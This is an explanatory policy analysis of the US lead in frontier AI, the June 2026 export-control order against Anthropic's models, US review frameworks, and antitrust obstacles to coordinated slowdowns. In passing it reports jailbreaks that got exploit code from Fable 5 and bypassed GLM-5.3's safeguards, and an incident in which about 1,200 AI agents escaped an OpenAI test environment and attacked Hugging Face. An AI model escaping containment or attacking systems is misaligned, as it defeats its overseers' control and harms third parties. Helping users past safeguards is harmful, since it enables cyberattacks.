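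However, the US government can change its controls on chip sales, and has done so repeatedly. It restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, tightened the rules a year later, and in April 2025 required licences even for the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. It lifted that restriction in July, and China then began to restrict H20 imports itself. By April 2026 Nvidia was preparing to sell China the more powerful H200. A US rule now requires an assessment of whether a sale to China would divert chips from American customers, but IFP complains that the rule includes no method for making one. A future administration could therefore reduce the US lead by allowing more chip sales to China.

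Better defences against distillation might widen US firms' lead in capability. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, so that it gains some of the stronger model's abilities without the cost of developing them. In September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of large-scale, unauthorised distillation. Beijing rejected the accusation and said distillation is common in the industry. Ahmed suggests that export controls, the crackdown on distillation and China's still immature chips could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

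That depends on how much of China's progress is copying, and there are good reasons to think much of it isn't. Thezvi thinks distillation from Claude clearly helps explain Kimi K3 but is nowhere near the whole explanation. Interconnects argues that people who focus on distillation overlook the market in training environments, the simulated tasks on which developers now train their models. US laboratories pay enormous sums for new environments, and followers later buy them at a steep discount, which blocking distillation would not prevent.

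### What could narrow it

Chinese developers have become good at getting more out of their chips. Moonshot reports that design changes made Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2 at turning compute and data into capability, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world's largest open-weight AI model*. In theory, that is worth as much as having 2.5 times as many chips. But US firms also make efficiency gains, and they can study the designs Moonshot publishes, so China's gains help it catch up only if they are larger or harder to copy.

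The number of Chinese laboratories may matter more. Gul (2026) writes in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that the US frontier is largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while dozens of Chinese companies build competitive models, so China would still be competitive if one or two of them failed. Strong models also come from unexpected companies, such as the food-delivery company Meituan, which released LongCat 2.0 in June 2026 after training it entirely on Chinese chips. This suggests that Chinese chips are now good enough and that the main problem is their limited supply.

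Having many laboratories makes that problem worse because they share the same small supply. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) criticises China for allocating chips to companies inefficiently, but expects it to remain at least a close second. The laboratories are also small. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* reports that DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025.

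Qian doubts several other supposed Chinese advantages. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but power is useless for AI without chips. Its talent pool is large, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025. However, that figure covers only people who had arrived by 2019, and fewer researchers have been moving to the United States since. People of Chinese origin make up more than a third of the top AI researchers in the United States, so a lasting fall in arrivals would eventually hurt the country, though probably over years and not within the few months that currently separate it from China.

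The most serious threat to the US lead is probably a crisis over Taiwan. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, makes the advanced wafers for the leading US AI chips and does much of the packaging that joins the chips to their memory, according to Epoch AI's data on chip components. If a war or blockade stopped production, US firms would keep the chips they have but could add few new ones. China would suffer too, and Epoch AI estimates that it is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. But a leader that can't get new chips is easier to catch, especially for a follower that is only months behind and mostly needs to reproduce existing work.

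US firms' lead in computing power looks safe for several years unless Washington allows advanced chips to be sold to China or Taiwan stops supplying them to US firms. US firms have also kept their lead in capability through every Chinese breakthrough so far, though it has never been large. It would break with that trend if Chinese firms overtook them or if US firms pulled far ahead.

### What a lead of a few months is worth

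If followers are only months behind, US dominance means that US firms reach each capability first and can use it on a larger scale, but followers soon have it too.

In April 2026, for example, Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model could build sophisticated software exploits on its own. It gave access only to trusted defenders, who used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Within five months the Chinese company Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with strong skills of the same kind. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Barry estimates a similar delay of six to seven months for the same model.

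A five-month lead was long enough to repair a lot of software but much too short to negotiate a treaty. If a US-led arrangement restricted a dangerous capability, everyone else would have about five months to prepare. After that, other developers would have the capability, and the restriction would bind only the firms that had accepted it. The lead also limits how long those firms could pause on their own.

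US firms' lead in capability matters more than its length in months suggests, because they also have far more compute. The United States has 72% of the world's AI compute and China has 10%, so the United States could run about seven copies of the same model for every one that China could run. OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers report that their models already speed up their own research. If that research comes to depend mainly on how many copies a laboratory can run, a lead of a few months could start to grow, and the firms with the chips would have less reason to share them.

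## What legal reasons would firms have to join a US-led arrangement?

A firm might join a US-led arrangement because the US government could use export controls, federal contracts or the Defense Production Act against it if it refused, or because the government could protect it from antitrust lawsuits over cooperating with its rivals. In the only real test so far, in June 2026, the government got what it wanted before any court had ruled on whether it had the legal power.

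### The export-control case of June 2026

Export controls are laws that require government permission before listed goods, software or technology go to foreign countries or persons. Until 2026, the US government used them in AI almost entirely to restrict chips.

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted organisations for cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then found prompts that got round Fable's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter barred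 all foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they were, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious the flaw was. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) relays the government's case from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, that Anthropic refused, and that the flaw could have produced a working cyber weapon. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could write the same exploit, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7. Anthropic is not a neutral judge, but anyone with access to those models could repeat the test.

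On 26 June a second letter allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations without a licence. The letter also recorded Anthropic's promise to work with the government on standards and releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on Fable 5, which returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Mythos 5 returned only for a set of US organisations.

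By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government wider early access to its models, staff to work alongside official evaluators, and compute for government research. It had done some of this before, but no statute required any of it.

The legal basis for the order was doubtful. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies it as an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that a particular company now needs a licence. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls this one's breadth unprecedented. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such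 as Russia and China, yet it applied to all foreigners.

It is also unclear whether using a model counts as an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Giving someone a model's weights plainly releases technology, but a Fable user only sends a prompt and gets an answer, and Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The government could reply that a rival might copy the model by distillation. The Harvard Law Review finds this reply weak because the deemed-export rule exempts compiled software, even though a determined engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

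Rozenshtein is more sympathetic and thinks some of the model's answers might count as controlled technology if they helped someone carry out a cyberattack. That would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify banning all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters didn't work, which was the point in dispute. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

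Anthropic obeyed within hours anyway. A court might have taken months to rule, and every day of defiance would have risked penalties and a worse relationship with the government. What the government can do before a court rules matters more to a firm in that position than whether the government would eventually win.

The order restricted only who could use two models and did not forbid Anthropic from training another. But an order that keeps foreign employees away from a model's weights can disrupt research, and Rozenshtein points out that it might exclude the people needed to fix the problem.

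### How chip controls reach foreign firms

US export controls also cover some goods that never enter the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip made abroad can need a US licence if the manufacturer used certain American technology, software or machinery. The US government used the rule against the Chinese company Huawei in 2020 and extended it to advanced AI chips in October 2022. TSMC's factories in Taiwan use American tools, so TSMC needs US permission to make a restricted AI chip for a Chinese customer, even if Chinese engineers designed the chip.

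This gives Washington some influence over almost any developer that needs the best chips. The world's stock of chips is growing so fast that a company that couldn't buy any for a year would fall well behind. However, the controls affect only future purchases, so a firm would keep the chips it already has.

The export rules are also only as strict as the current administration wants. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have capped chip exports by country and put some model weights on the control list. The Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, saying it stifled American innovation. This left the export rules with no standing category for frontier models, which is probably one reason Commerce resorted to a private letter a year later.

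### The voluntary framework

Ten days before the Anthropic order, President Trump signed an executive order titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order required agencies to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on a classified test of their hacking abilities. The government also helps choose the partners who get early access. Under one clause, nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence.

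Officials presented the finished framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House on 4 August. The companies agreed to it, and the administration declined to publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes some of the terms, based on press reports and people familiar with the process. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but officials have not clearly defined either phrase. Developers should submit a model when it is nearly ready for launch. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment where even the developer's staff have limited access. The limited access could harm a laboratory more than the delay to its launch, since laboratories now use unreleased models in their own research.

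Smaller laboratories complain that a few dominant firms are shaping the rules in private. The framework seems to leave out open-weight models, and companies that make them don't know whether they could submit one voluntarily. Some fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. But a developer outside the framework faces fewer obstacles while it tries to catch up. Leaving out open-weight models would also exclude the leading Chinese models, which Washington worries about most.

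*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October article in the legal publication Lawfare, called the result a "de facto" licensing system. Conner had made the argument in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. In Conner's view, the framework is voluntary in name only, because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. Two weeks after the Anthropic order, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

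Sacks's version of events supports Conner, probably more than Sacks intended. If the government asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw Fable and imposed export controls when the company refused, the request was not optional in practice. Washington's system still lacks features of a proper licensing system, such as public criteria and deadlines. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that the government may reasonably review dangerous models before release, but wants it to publish the threshold that triggers a review, as export rules have long done for encryption.

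Federal contracts also give firms a reason to join. According to an analysis in Lawfare, the government can make the framework a condition of doing business with it, without any law that mentions a licence. This works only on firms that want government contracts, and a firm could decide that the contracts aren't worth accepting the framework.

Conner also says it is unresolved whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before Fable launched. If the framework ruled out such tests, a firm that joined the US-led arrangement would find it harder to take part in an international one.

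### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president broader powers over industry. The president can require a company to accept orders that serve national defence and to fill them before its other orders, and can allocate materials, services and facilities. A government AI project could therefore get Nvidia's chips or use Amazon's data centres ahead of other customers. Another part of the Act lets the government demand information from industry. President Biden relied on it in a 2023 executive order that made developers report their largest training runs and the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

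It is much less clear that a president could use the Act to merge the leading laboratories into one project. Nothing in the Act plainly lets the president take over a company, hand its model weights to a competitor or make its engineers work for the state. Someone who favours a broad reading can cite the words "services" and "facilities", and a definition of national defence that includes protecting critical infrastructure. But in 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. The original Act allowed the president to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. Modern courts also expect clear wording from Congress before they accept that it has delegated decisions of great economic importance.

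In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) argue that the administration lacks the authority even to require tests of frontier models before release. If they are right, it very probably can't order the developers to merge.

The Act is also an awkward basis for slowing AI down, because its main purpose is to secure supplies for defence. A president could divert chips from commercial training to defence work, which would slow the firms indirectly, but an order to stop training would be hard to present as an order for goods. The Act therefore gives firms more reason to cooperate with a joint development project than to accept a limit on how fast they develop AI.

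### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

Antitrust law gives firms a reason to want the government involved, because it restricts agreements among competitors. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, courts condemn some kinds of agreement without examining their effects, including price fixing and deals whose only purpose is to limit output. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

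If three laboratories agreed not to train a larger model for a year, a court could treat the agreement as a deal to limit output, because customers pay for better models, and rule it illegal outright. The firms' good intentions might not help. In 1978 an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because the Sherman Act does not let competitors decide that competition itself is bad for the public.

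Felstead (2026) warned in June, in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic was then suggesting. Holland & Knight later suggested that firms would face less legal risk if they invested jointly in safety research while each set its own timetable. But this would not end the race, since any of them could still speed up.

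The problem became urgent after about 1,200 AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test environment in July, and hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited the incident in an essay that urged the industry to slow down. He proposed that each firm first admit independent evaluators, which requires no deal with competitors. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits, perhaps including limits on training compute, and other governments would join later. Amodei wrote that the US government would have to mediate the discussions or "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but replied that companies did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption to start.

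The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because "safety" covers very different kinds of cooperation. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*, OpenAI had already been working with both competitors for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. If the companies were warning each other about dangerous flaws, that was probably lawful, but agreeing on how much compute each may use would carry far more legal risk.

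Six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports their argument that the companies' leaders made an illegal pact when they publicly endorsed the essay, and that slower progress would make the plaintiffs' subscriptions worth less. The plaintiffs must prove an agreement, which courts don't infer merely because competitors act alike, and praise for an essay is weak evidence of one. But a limit on pace would need written terms and inspections to work, and those would prove that an agreement existed. Successful plaintiffs recover three times their losses, and these four want to represent paid subscribers across the country, so the damages could be very large.

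### How the government could protect them

Informal encouragement from officials doesn't give firms immunity from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued before the Supreme Court that federal officials had known about and approved of their scheme to prop up petrol prices. The Court held that this gave them no immunity, because Congress had set a procedure for obtaining approval and the companies had not followed it.

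A law or a binding order would work much better than an agreement between firms. A statute that capped training compute would have to pass Congress, but it would raise few antitrust problems, because firms that each obey the same rule have not made an agreement with one another.

Guidance from the antitrust agencies is easier to get but protects less. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cautions that this doesn't necessarily settle questions about the pace of development or the timing of releases. Guidance also applies only to the agencies' own actions. Subscribers and state governments can still sue, though a court may find the guidance persuasive.

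Congress could also pass an exemption. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow one that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and certain attempts by Chinese companies to extract information from them. It would protect firms that warn each other, but apparently not firms that agree to slow down together.

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, on voluntary agreements, is the closest thing to a ready-made antitrust waiver. The president, or an agency acting for the president, must first find that there may be a direct threat to national defence or to preparedness for it. The agency then brings companies together to draft an agreement, at meetings that a federal official chairs and the antitrust authorities can attend. Before the agreement takes effect, the attorney general must find that no less anticompetitive agreement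 could reasonably achieve its purpose. A company that keeps to the terms then has a defence against federal and state antitrust claims, including private ones. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used the procedure in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. Most of the Act's other powers expire unless Congress renews them, but section 708 is permanent.

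An agreement to hold back models that could attack power grids would probably fit section 708, given the Act's broad definition of national defence. A general slowdown to address distant risks would be harder to fit. The firms can't start the process without the government in either case, so the protection is available only if the administration wants them to coordinate.

US antitrust officials have not sounded keen on an exemption for AI companies. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said in a personal capacity that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. The worry is that large firms would use regulation and an exemption together to keep out challengers. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, made a similar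 complaint. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming and offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, argued that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it. Other antitrust experts made a similar criticism of Amodei's proposal, according to The Indian Express, saying that existing legal doctrines already allow companies to coordinate on preventing catastrophic risks.

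These critics are probably right about sharing threat information. It is much harder to see how firms could lawfully agree on a pace without an exemption, and some critics may well think firms shouldn't be able to.

### Why a treaty would not be enough

An international agreement would not by itself protect the firms from antitrust claims. A treaty that the United States hasn't joined doesn't change US antitrust law, and even one it has ratified often has no force in American courts until Congress passes a law to carry it out. Foreign approval doesn't help much either. In 1993 the Supreme Court let antitrust claims proceed against London reinsurers whose conduct was lawful in Britain, because they could have obeyed both countries' laws. A firm might have a defence if a foreign government had compelled it to act, but not if it had only followed a voluntary code. If OpenAI and Google slowed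 down under an international agreement that Congress had never adopted, their subscribers could still sue.

This is a good reason for US firms to want the US government involved from the start, but it doesn't show that US involvement alone is enough. European Union competition law also restricts agreements that limit technical development, and a US waiver would not bind European regulators. Firms that sell in both markets would need legal protection in both.

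The threats have a different weakness as a basis for a global programme, because they push firms to follow whatever policy the president has at the time. Fear of another export-control letter might bring Anthropic or OpenAI into an arrangement that the White House supports. If a later president opposed it, the same fear would give the firms a reason to leave.

### DeepMind, Mistral and the Chinese firms

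The US government can constrain Google DeepMind by giving orders to its parent, Alphabet. According to the Harvard Law Review, the Anthropic letter's definition of foreign nationals included companies not incorporated in the United States. A similar letter about Gemini would therefore cover DeepMind's British company, and British engineers in London could lose access to a model they had helped build. Google could respond by moving still more of its AI work to California.

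The US government has less legal power over Mistral, the French developer. The Defense Production Act gives the president no general power over a French company's work in France, and US export controls don't normally cover models that a French company develops there. But Mistral trains on Nvidia chips and needs the US government to keep allowing their sale. It could also face US antitrust claims if it agreed with American rivals to slow down and the agreement directly and substantially affected customers in the United States.

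Washington can restrict Chinese firms' access to chips, but it can't make them submit a model for review or stop a training run in China. Many of their best models are also open-weight and have no "American off switch", in the words of the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls still work after a developer publishes its weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Chinese developers already face the chip controls whatever they do, so the controls would give them a reason to join a US-led arrangement only if Washington offered to relax the restrictions in return and Beijing believed the offer would outlast the administration that made it.

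## Would firms join a US-led arrangement before an international one?

The biggest US developers have signed most of the voluntary arrangements governments have offered them, whether from Washington, Seoul or Brussels. Google and Meta are partial exceptions. Both agreed to a US framework in August 2026 but stayed out of an international declaration that November. Signing these pledges placed little burden on the firms, though, so it is weak evidence of what they would do if joining meant slowing down.

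### What a firm gets from Washington

Since the export-control order against Anthropic in June 2026, firms' strongest motive for joining has probably been fear of unilateral US controls. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that month that agreed standards would help ensure "ongoing and continued access to the frontier models", according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026). Only the US government can offer that assurance, because it is the government that would impose the controls.

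The federal government might also protect firms from state regulation. Stanford HAI reports that US states passed a record number of AI bills in 2025. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to disclose their safety protocols and report incidents. A firm might accept one federal scheme in return for relief from many state ones, but the federal government has so far struggled to provide it. The Senate removed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a spending bill in July 2025, and President Trump's December executive order against state AI laws can't repeal them.

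The US government protects its technology companies abroad through diplomacy. Vice President JD Vance told a Paris summit in February 2025 that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments putting more pressure on them, according to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*.

Federal money is a relatively weak inducement for firms to join a US-led arrangement first. Stanford HAI puts federal AI contracts and grants at about $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024, less than a tenth of what private investors put into US AI companies in 2025. But European public contracts over the same period came to only about $3.7 billion, so a firm that wants government customers would still turn to the US government first.

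Firms also want help with security. In 2023 the White House hosted a meeting on cybersecurity threats at the companies' request, according to AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policy documents. A firm can hire good security engineers, but it has no intelligence agency to warn it when a foreign state is trying to steal its models.

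A say in drafting is also valuable, but firms can get that outside the US framework. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice for AI models have a taskforce that works on how to apply it, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). A firm that wants influence therefore has a reason to join both the US framework and the European code.

Firms also want their rivals to be bound, which is harder to achieve. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the laboratories as unable to slow down alone. A US-led arrangement could solve this problem among OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, but not between them and Chinese developers such as Alibaba and Moonshot. Because US firms lead by only a few months, they would want the Chinese developers included in anything longer than a brief pause, which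 would require an international arrangement.

### Why a firm might hold out

The obvious drawback for firms is delay. By Cloutier and colleagues' figures, a new frontier model appears every 51 days, so a full 30-day government review could take up more than half the time before another firm's next release.

Secrecy is another concern, because outside testers and officials learn things that a company wants to keep from competitors. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lets the firms that made the commitments withhold sensitive commercial information from the public if disclosure would do disproportionate harm, but they are still supposed to share more detail with trusted bodies such as their home governments. The US government is therefore the natural recipient of an American firm's information, even under an international pledge.

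The risk of losing foreign customers may be US firms' best reason to keep some distance from the White House. After the order against Anthropic, President Macron of France warned that US firms could lose value if they switch off access like a light, according to SecurityWeek's *French President Urges US to Share Cutting-Edge AI and Democracies to Cooperate*. He also promised more money for French AI in case cooperation broke down. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) reports that the order heightened European and Canadian worries about an American "kill switch". A US-led arrangement with published rules might calm those customers, but one that left everything to the president's discretion would worry them more.

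That discretion also makes it hard for firms to plan. The administration that imposed export controls on Anthropic took office promising to remove barriers to AI development. The dispute was partly personal, and according to The National (2026), Trump called the company "radical left" and "woke" on social media.

### Who signed what

The table lists the main arrangements since 2023. All were voluntary, though the EU's code rests on a binding law.

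| Arrangement | Companies and home countries | What they agreed to |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7, all US | Test models before release, protect weights, report capabilities and limits |
| Later White House rounds, September 2023 and July 2024 | 9: 7 US, 1 Canada, 1 UK | Much the same, with a wider range of models |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16: 9 US, 2 South Korea, 2 UAE, 1 each from Canada, China and France | Publish a safety framework, and halt a model if its risks stay too high |
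| US testing agreements, August 2024 | Anthropic and OpenAI, both US | Give a government institute access to new models |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | 21: 8 US, most others European; xAI accepted one chapter | Follow set practices to show compliance with the EU's AI Act |
| US framework, August 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others | Give the government access up to 30 days early |
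| Paris Call, November 2026 | 10: 4 US, 1 each from Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the UK | Allow independent testing, share warnings, be able to shut models down |

Judging by dates alone, firms seem to have joined a US-led arrangement before an international one. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to the White House's voluntary AI commitments in July 2023, and Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I* (2023) described all seven as American. Adobe, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Canada's Cohere and Britain's Stability AI joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

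The Seoul commitments came ten months after the White House commitments, and all seven companies that signed the first set signed the second. The Seoul text repeats the eight White House pledges one after another, from testing by hired attackers to research on "the world's greatest challenges". This is good evidence that a US arrangement can become the basis for an international one. However, the White House had consulted 20 other governments, including Japan, Kenya and the UK, about its commitments, so they were not purely American.

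Most of the foreign companies that signed the Seoul commitments had not signed the White House ones. TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* lists seven foreign companies among the 16 original signatories: Cohere, France's Mistral, South Korea's Naver and Samsung, China's Zhipu, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Only Cohere had signed the White House commitments. Britain and South Korea secured the Seoul pledges, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, and it is hard to imagine Zhipu signing the same text at the White House. One American company, xAI, also never joined the White House commitments, so its first pledge in the table was the one at Seoul.

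Testing agreements don't show a clear order either. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, access to major new models before and after release. But Anthropic had already let the UK AI Safety Institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch that June, and the UK institute shared its results with the US one.

### The European code

The EU's code of practice is a better test, because the US government openly disliked it. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the administration accused the European Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI signed anyway.

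Google agreed to sign but warned that parts of the EU's AI Act could have unintended consequences. The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) also quotes xAI, which called some of the requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an overreach. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused the whole code. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek did not sign either, according to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

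A company that refuses the code must still comply with the AI Act and prove its compliance some other way. Signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty, and Bertuzzi reported that they could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. Signing was therefore the easier way to obey a law that already applied to the firms, and the US government's objections didn't outweigh that advantage, except perhaps for Meta. The firms seem to care more about a binding law in a market they want to keep than about the US government's approval.

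### What the firms asked for in 2026

On 17 June 2026, about a dozen technology executives joined the G7 leaders for a closed lunch at Évian-les-Bains in France. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* relays what anonymous sources told CNBC about the meeting. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules. Amodei wanted its members to cooperate on access to frontier models, on chip trade that excludes China, and on the risks of cyberattacks and bioterrorism. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, reportedly agreed that the United States could lead.

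Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for an international forum to set testing standards and analyse risks impartially. PYMNTS counts him among the supporters of a US-led coalition and The Next Web does not, but the two proposals were probably more similar than this difference suggests. Lehane told reporters that the United States would lead the process. Axios' *New global order* (2026) reports that Hassabis wanted the "U.S.-led standards body" to work closely with other democracies. Altman also told the leaders that OpenAI was an American company under American law, but assured them that it respected their sovereignty.

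The three wanted Washington to chair an arrangement that already had foreign members. None of them seems to have proposed that firms join a purely American one first and wait for other countries to follow. An international arrangement chaired by Washington would suit them well, since their own government would have the most say over the standards and their foreign customers would have some reason to trust the result. Amodei's request for American leadership is more surprising, because it came only five days after the US government had forced Anthropic's best models offline. Perhaps Amodei thought it was better for a government with that much power to be bound by a set of rules.

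The summit produced no joint declaration on AI. Macron said that several democracies would start building a platform for common standards, as Newswav's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards* reported.

Six weeks later, employees of the leading laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". A copy of the list, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), shows 1,134 signatories on 28 July, 267 of them anonymous. The total soon passed 1,200. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads safety work at Google DeepMind. Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* also lists France's Mistral among the signatories' employers.

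The signatories wrote that the world lacks the tools to control the pace of progress across the frontier. They asked the US government to "support an international effort" to develop those tools, so the effort they described would be international from the start. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) explains that the laboratories want someone to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

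It would be a mistake to treat this as 1,200 people who are ready to join the same programme. Comments that The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* collected show how much they disagree:

- John Schulman of Thinking Machines would rather the laboratories designed the mechanisms themselves before the US government stepped in (though antitrust law makes that risky).
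- Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but prefers a plan to a panicked reaction.
- Joshua Achiam of OpenAI doesn't know what form the tools should take, and hopes they won't become excessive.

Employees also can't commit their employers. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies. Senior people at Google DeepMind and Meta signed it too, but neither company joined the international declaration that followed in November.

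### The Paris Call

Macron gathered governments and companies again on 9 November 2026, this time to sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), a Turkish report based on a statement from the Canadian prime minister's office, lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia). Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also names Japan as a supporter, but the Canadian list does not.

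Developers promised to disclose their models' known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate the models, and build in ways to shut them down. Governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage and to open confidential channels for whistleblowers, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Both sides would publish non-sensitive test results in a shared repository and strengthen early warnings of serious incidents.

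The ten companies come from all seven G7 countries, but only two G7 governments, Canada and France, are on the Canadian list. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed even though the United States, whose treasury secretary was at the meeting, had not. This suggests that US firms don't need their own government to join an international arrangement before they do.

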